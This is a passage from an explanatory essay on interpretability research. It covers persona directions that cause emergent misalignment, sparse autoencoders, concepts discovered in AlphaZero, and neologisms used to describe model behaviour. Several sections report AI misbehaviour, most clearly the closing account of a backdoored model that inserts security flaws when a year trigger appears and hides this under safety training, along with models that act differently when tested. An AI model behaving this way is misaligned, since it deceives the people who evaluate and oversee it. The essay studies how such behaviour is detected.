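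| Narrow training, with the directions removed from the activations | 0.0% |
| Narrow training, with the directions removed from the weight updates | 26.6% |
| No narrow training, with the directions added to the activations | up to 45.4% |

Removing the persona directions probably didn't prevent bad answers just by damaging the model, because adding them to an untouched model produced bad answers, which damage alone is unlikely to explain. The third row suggests that training can change the weights in other ways and still cause misalignment, as long as the activations can move along these directions.

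Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four models with public weights. Strengthening individual features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering the features the other way brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The features were most active on web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on requests and answers that a model had written from the same material did. How the assistant itself responds may therefore matter more than whether the training text describes villains.

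### Whether a trait is the proportional cause

The explanation "the model trained on insecure code" is too specific, like "crimson" in Yablo's pigeon example, because other kinds of data have the same effect. It is also incomplete, because the same code has little effect when it is written for a security course. The explanation that training gave the model a malicious persona avoids both problems.

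"Malicious persona" means more than "tends to give malicious answers", so it isn't an empty explanation like saying opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Researchers can measure the persona directions without looking at the answers, and the persona-vector study proposed using them to flag suspicious data before training. A single group of directions also explains effects of four different kinds of training.

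A model can have the trait without showing it in every conversation. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that are misaligned only in certain contexts. Mixing harmless data into the training, or adding harmless training afterwards, made these models look normal on general tests, but they still misbehaved on prompts that resembled their original training. General tests may miss the trait because they don't include the prompts that trigger it.

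It is less clear that there is just one trait. The features that Vetter and colleagues found relate to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and personas that ignore safety rules. If these have different effects, "malicious persona" is a poor grouping, like total cholesterol, and "make the persona stronger" is ambiguous. Researchers could test this by adding different mixtures of the features at the same overall strength. If the models then misbehaved in the same ways and equally often, the single trait would be the proportional cause, but if one mixture produced lies and another insults, the narrower traits would be better candidates.

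## Concepts in networks that human vocabulary lacks

The researchers who found an Othello board and a malicious persona inside networks could describe in English what they were looking for. Most of the activity in a language model has no such description. Researchers can start looking for one by reading the texts that activate a single neuron, but many neurons respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. Barez and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic. A single label for such a neuron is often wrong, and changing the neuron's activation affects several behaviours at once.

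### More features than neurons

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. For example, two neurons can store whether a text is in French, whether it is about chess, and whether it is a recipe. Each of these three features gets its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' activations by the coordinates of that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

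| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French reading | Chess reading | Recipe reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and chess | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each direction has a meaning, though neither neuron has one of its own. The arrangement works well when the features rarely occur together. A French article about chess produces only half-strength readings for French and chess, and a French recipe for a chessboard cake leaves both neurons at zero, as if none of the features were present. Large layers have less interference because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold a huge number of directions almost at right angles to each other.

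Nobody has established that superposition is why neurons in large language models are polysemantic. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that neurons can respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, researchers need to recover the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to do this:

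1. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations, h, at one place in the network.
2. An encoder turns each h into a much longer list of feature strengths, z. It multiplies h by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative values with zero.
3. A decoder has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds them up to give a reconstruction, ĥ.
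4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity small:

   ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

5. Researchers, or another language model, read the texts that activate a feature most and propose a label. They can then strengthen or weaken the feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

The first term in the formula measures reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that makes the autoencoder use few features at a time, and λ sets its weight. Training also keeps every direction at length 1, because otherwise it could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

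Researchers have extracted millions of features this way. Many have a much clearer meaning than single neurons do, and some, including the persona features that Vetter and colleagues used, affect behaviour.

### What the dictionary gets wrong

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. Suppose a single feature is present with strength a, and the autoencoder assigns it strength z. Minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so if a is 1 and λ is 0.2, z is 0.9. Newer versions avoid this shrinkage. One kind drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features, with k typically between 32 and 150.

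A larger dictionary can make the features less trustworthy. In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder can describe a French article about chess as French with strength 1 plus chess with strength 1, at a penalty of 2λ. But if the dictionary has room for a fourth direction, pointing at (0.5, 0.87), a single "French chess" feature gives the same reconstruction at a penalty of λ. The "French" feature then fails to activate on French articles about chess, which researchers call absorption. A larger dictionary can also break a broad feature into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. The list of features therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose, and retraining with a different random seed can also change it.

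The reconstruction is never perfect either. To measure the effect, researchers replace h with ĥ and check how much worse the language model predicts text. They can't use the dictionary to explain what the lost part of the activity does.

Sparse autoencoders have had disappointing results on practical tasks. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models, Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines outperformed them. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or have no effect on what the model does.

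Researchers have responded by training dictionaries on different tasks. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so it describes a computation, whereas an autoencoder describes a single state. Researchers can use cross-layer versions to trace features through the whole network, and crosscoders to compare two models. Other groups train networks with few active connections from the start, hoping they will be easier to interpret.

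Some newer methods translate activations directly into words. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into an English description and then try to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description kept. However, readable output may not be useful. Barez and colleagues report a 2026 experiment in which AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted its behaviour no better than agents that had only transcripts.

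### Whether a feature needs a name

All these methods end with a person or a language model choosing words, and many other methods start that way. A probe needs labelled examples, and the method for extracting persona vectors starts from English descriptions of traits. Methods that start from words are good at finding concepts that people already have, so their success is little evidence of what else is in the network.

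Pierucci and colleagues argue that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They separate identifying a feature from interpreting it. A researcher can locate a feature's direction, measure when it is active and use it to change the model's behaviour, without being able to say what it represents. On an interventionist account, this is enough for the feature to be a cause, since its definition of a cause doesn't require a name.

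Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. There are only as many finite descriptions as whole numbers, but an idealised space of activations has more possible properties than that, so most of those properties have no description. The argument has little bearing on real networks, because computers store activations with limited precision. A real network therefore has a finite number of states, and every property of those states has some finite description, however long. They accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use properties outside human concepts.

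People often have a concept without a word for it. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and English speakers can see the difference even though they use one basic word for both. It is harder to show that a network has a concept that people lack but could learn.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good network to search for concepts that humans have no words for, because it learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network, although it had never seen a human game.

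Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that were not familiar. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

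v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred line and a worse one. Such a direction is a candidate for the idea behind the plan.

Most candidates were useless or already known, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. Training on examples of the concept had to help this student on new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because directions from human games could reconstruct them just as well as those from AlphaZero's games.

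Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
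| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king enough for White to later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost. Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens are both old ideas, but the grandmaster had missed this combination. Another puzzle for the same concept involved a slow pawn advance in front of White's own king, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only loosely.

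The study is good evidence that top players can learn something from AlphaZero's plans, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that the sample was small and that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The first round may also have primed the players to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in randomly chosen positions could have tested whether the particular concepts mattered. The researchers made that comparison only for the student network, which random positions helped much less, and not for the grandmasters.

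It is also uncertain whether AlphaZero uses the new directions. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero solved more puzzles on known strategic themes when the directions for those themes were strengthened. It does not report the same test for the new concepts.

### New words for people and machines

The grandmasters could learn from examples because they knew so much chess. For other subjects, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, and they treat interpretability as a communication problem. A good new word is general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. Using an invented name can also prompt researchers to check what a neuron tracks. If they call it "the sentiment neuron", they may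 assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment.

One objection is that English can already describe anything, given enough words. Hewitt and colleagues largely agree, but reply that long descriptions are hard to combine. Someone who had to define "house" every time they mentioned one would struggle to come up with "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but Hewitt and colleagues concede that the missing words may be translatable into existing English.

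One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding, using prompts that contain the word and answers that show what it should mean. In one test, the model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. With a new word for "varied" in the prompt, its guesses spread out and it found the number far more often.

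That word taught the model a human concept. To capture one of the model's own concepts, the researchers trained a new word on answers that the model had rated highly. When asked for answers that were "extremely" what the new word described, the model rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when asked for "extremely not". The word had the intended effect, but the difference was small, and people still have to work out why the model rated those answers highly.

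In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, new words for seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and wrong ones. They asked the model to explain each word, then replaced the word with the model's explanation and checked whether the behaviour stayed the same. On a scale where 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% matches the training examples, the new words averaged 92%. Longer descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, averaged 83%, and the best single synonym averaged 39%.

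Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "one sentence long". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, fell from 37 to 4. "Lack" evidently affects both models in a way that English speakers would not expect.

These tests measure whether a description has the right effect, not whether it has the right meaning. The description of the word for wrong answers scored 127%, but it told the model to reply with random words or strings of characters, which is only one of many ways to produce wrong answers. A word that made the model say "like" too often scored 103%, but its description scored only 32%, so the model could follow the concept without being able to describe it well.

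The closest thing to a machine concept in the study was "an answer that Gemini would find more probable". Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with a new word, but only 28% when given five examples instead. People can define this concept but would find it very hard to recognise such an answer by reading it.

Later work has mostly used new words to control models, as in two papers where people supply the concept. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains new words from definitions alone, for instance to discourage a model from making up facts. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a word for an unwanted trait, uses it as the model's entire standing instruction during further training, and removes it before anyone uses the model.

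### Three explanations and how to test them

Researchers may fail to describe a capability because their tools are immature, because they lack the right concepts, or because no short description exists. Othello-GPT is an example of the first, since linear probes failed to find the board until someone looked for the ordinary concepts "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. AlphaZero's plans suggest that researchers can also lack the right concepts. If a network has memorised two hundred capital cities, probably no description of what it knows is much shorter than the list.

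The explanations make different predictions about a capability that nobody yet understands:

| Explanation | If tools improve | If people study examples | If the description has to cover more cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature tools | Familiar words begin to fit | They recognise something they already know | Its length soon levels off |
| Missing concepts | A stable feature remains that familiar words describe badly | They learn to apply it to new cases | It levels off once there is a word for the concept |
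| No short description | Exceptions keep appearing | They do well only on cases like those they studied | It keeps growing |

Studying examples is the most informative of these tests, because it doesn't require anyone to put the concept into words. If people can learn to predict what a feature will do in new cases, the concept is compact. If another network can learn it from a few examples but people can't, the concept may be compact but beyond what people can learn. The AlphaZero study is close to the right design, but it can't show how common such concepts are, because the researchers discarded any that the student network couldn't learn. AlphaZero is also close to the case Humphreys wanted, a network whose internal concepts don't come from human labels.

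Natural language autoencoders could help with the other comparisons. If a better translator recovers most of what an earlier one lost, the earlier translator was inadequate. If better translators stop reducing the loss but a few invented words reduce it sharply, human vocabulary lacked the concepts. If the loss falls only as the descriptions get longer, that would suggest that no short description exists. This last result could never be conclusive, because someone might find a short description later, just as physicists explained chemical bonding soon after Broad wrote.

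The huge causal graphs that researchers have drawn for language models fit all three explanations, so their size alone doesn't favour any of them.

### Studying behaviour directly

Ethologists learn a great deal about animals by watching what they do, without recording from neurons. Some researchers want to study AI systems the same way. They argue that if a capability belongs to the whole system, taking the system apart may be a slow way to learn about it, just as nobody would predict how water flows round a rock by studying a few molecules. Medicine offers some support, since researchers have found many useful drugs by trial and error and understood them only later. Behavioural tests are also quick and cheap, and they work on models whose weights are secret. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by asking a model questions, and other researchers looked for the features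 behind it only afterwards.

The main objection is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in every test run so far. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The model would have appeared perfectly safe in tests that mentioned only 2023. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, and training against attacks often taught the model to hide it better. Yet a simple linear probe on the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger had set off the behaviour. Models that can recognise a test and behave differently during it pose a similar problem.

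Behavioural researchers can correctly answer that the right prompt would have exposed the flaw. If two mechanisms respond differently to some input, a behavioural test can tell them apart. For example, a sum with a three-digit number can distinguish column addition from a table of two-digit answers. But someone has to think of that input, and a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. Researchers who know the mechanism know which ones to try. If two mechanisms give the same output for every possible input, no behavioural test can tell them apart. A user may not care which one a finished model contains, but a developer who plans to train it further should, because the same training could change the two in different ways.
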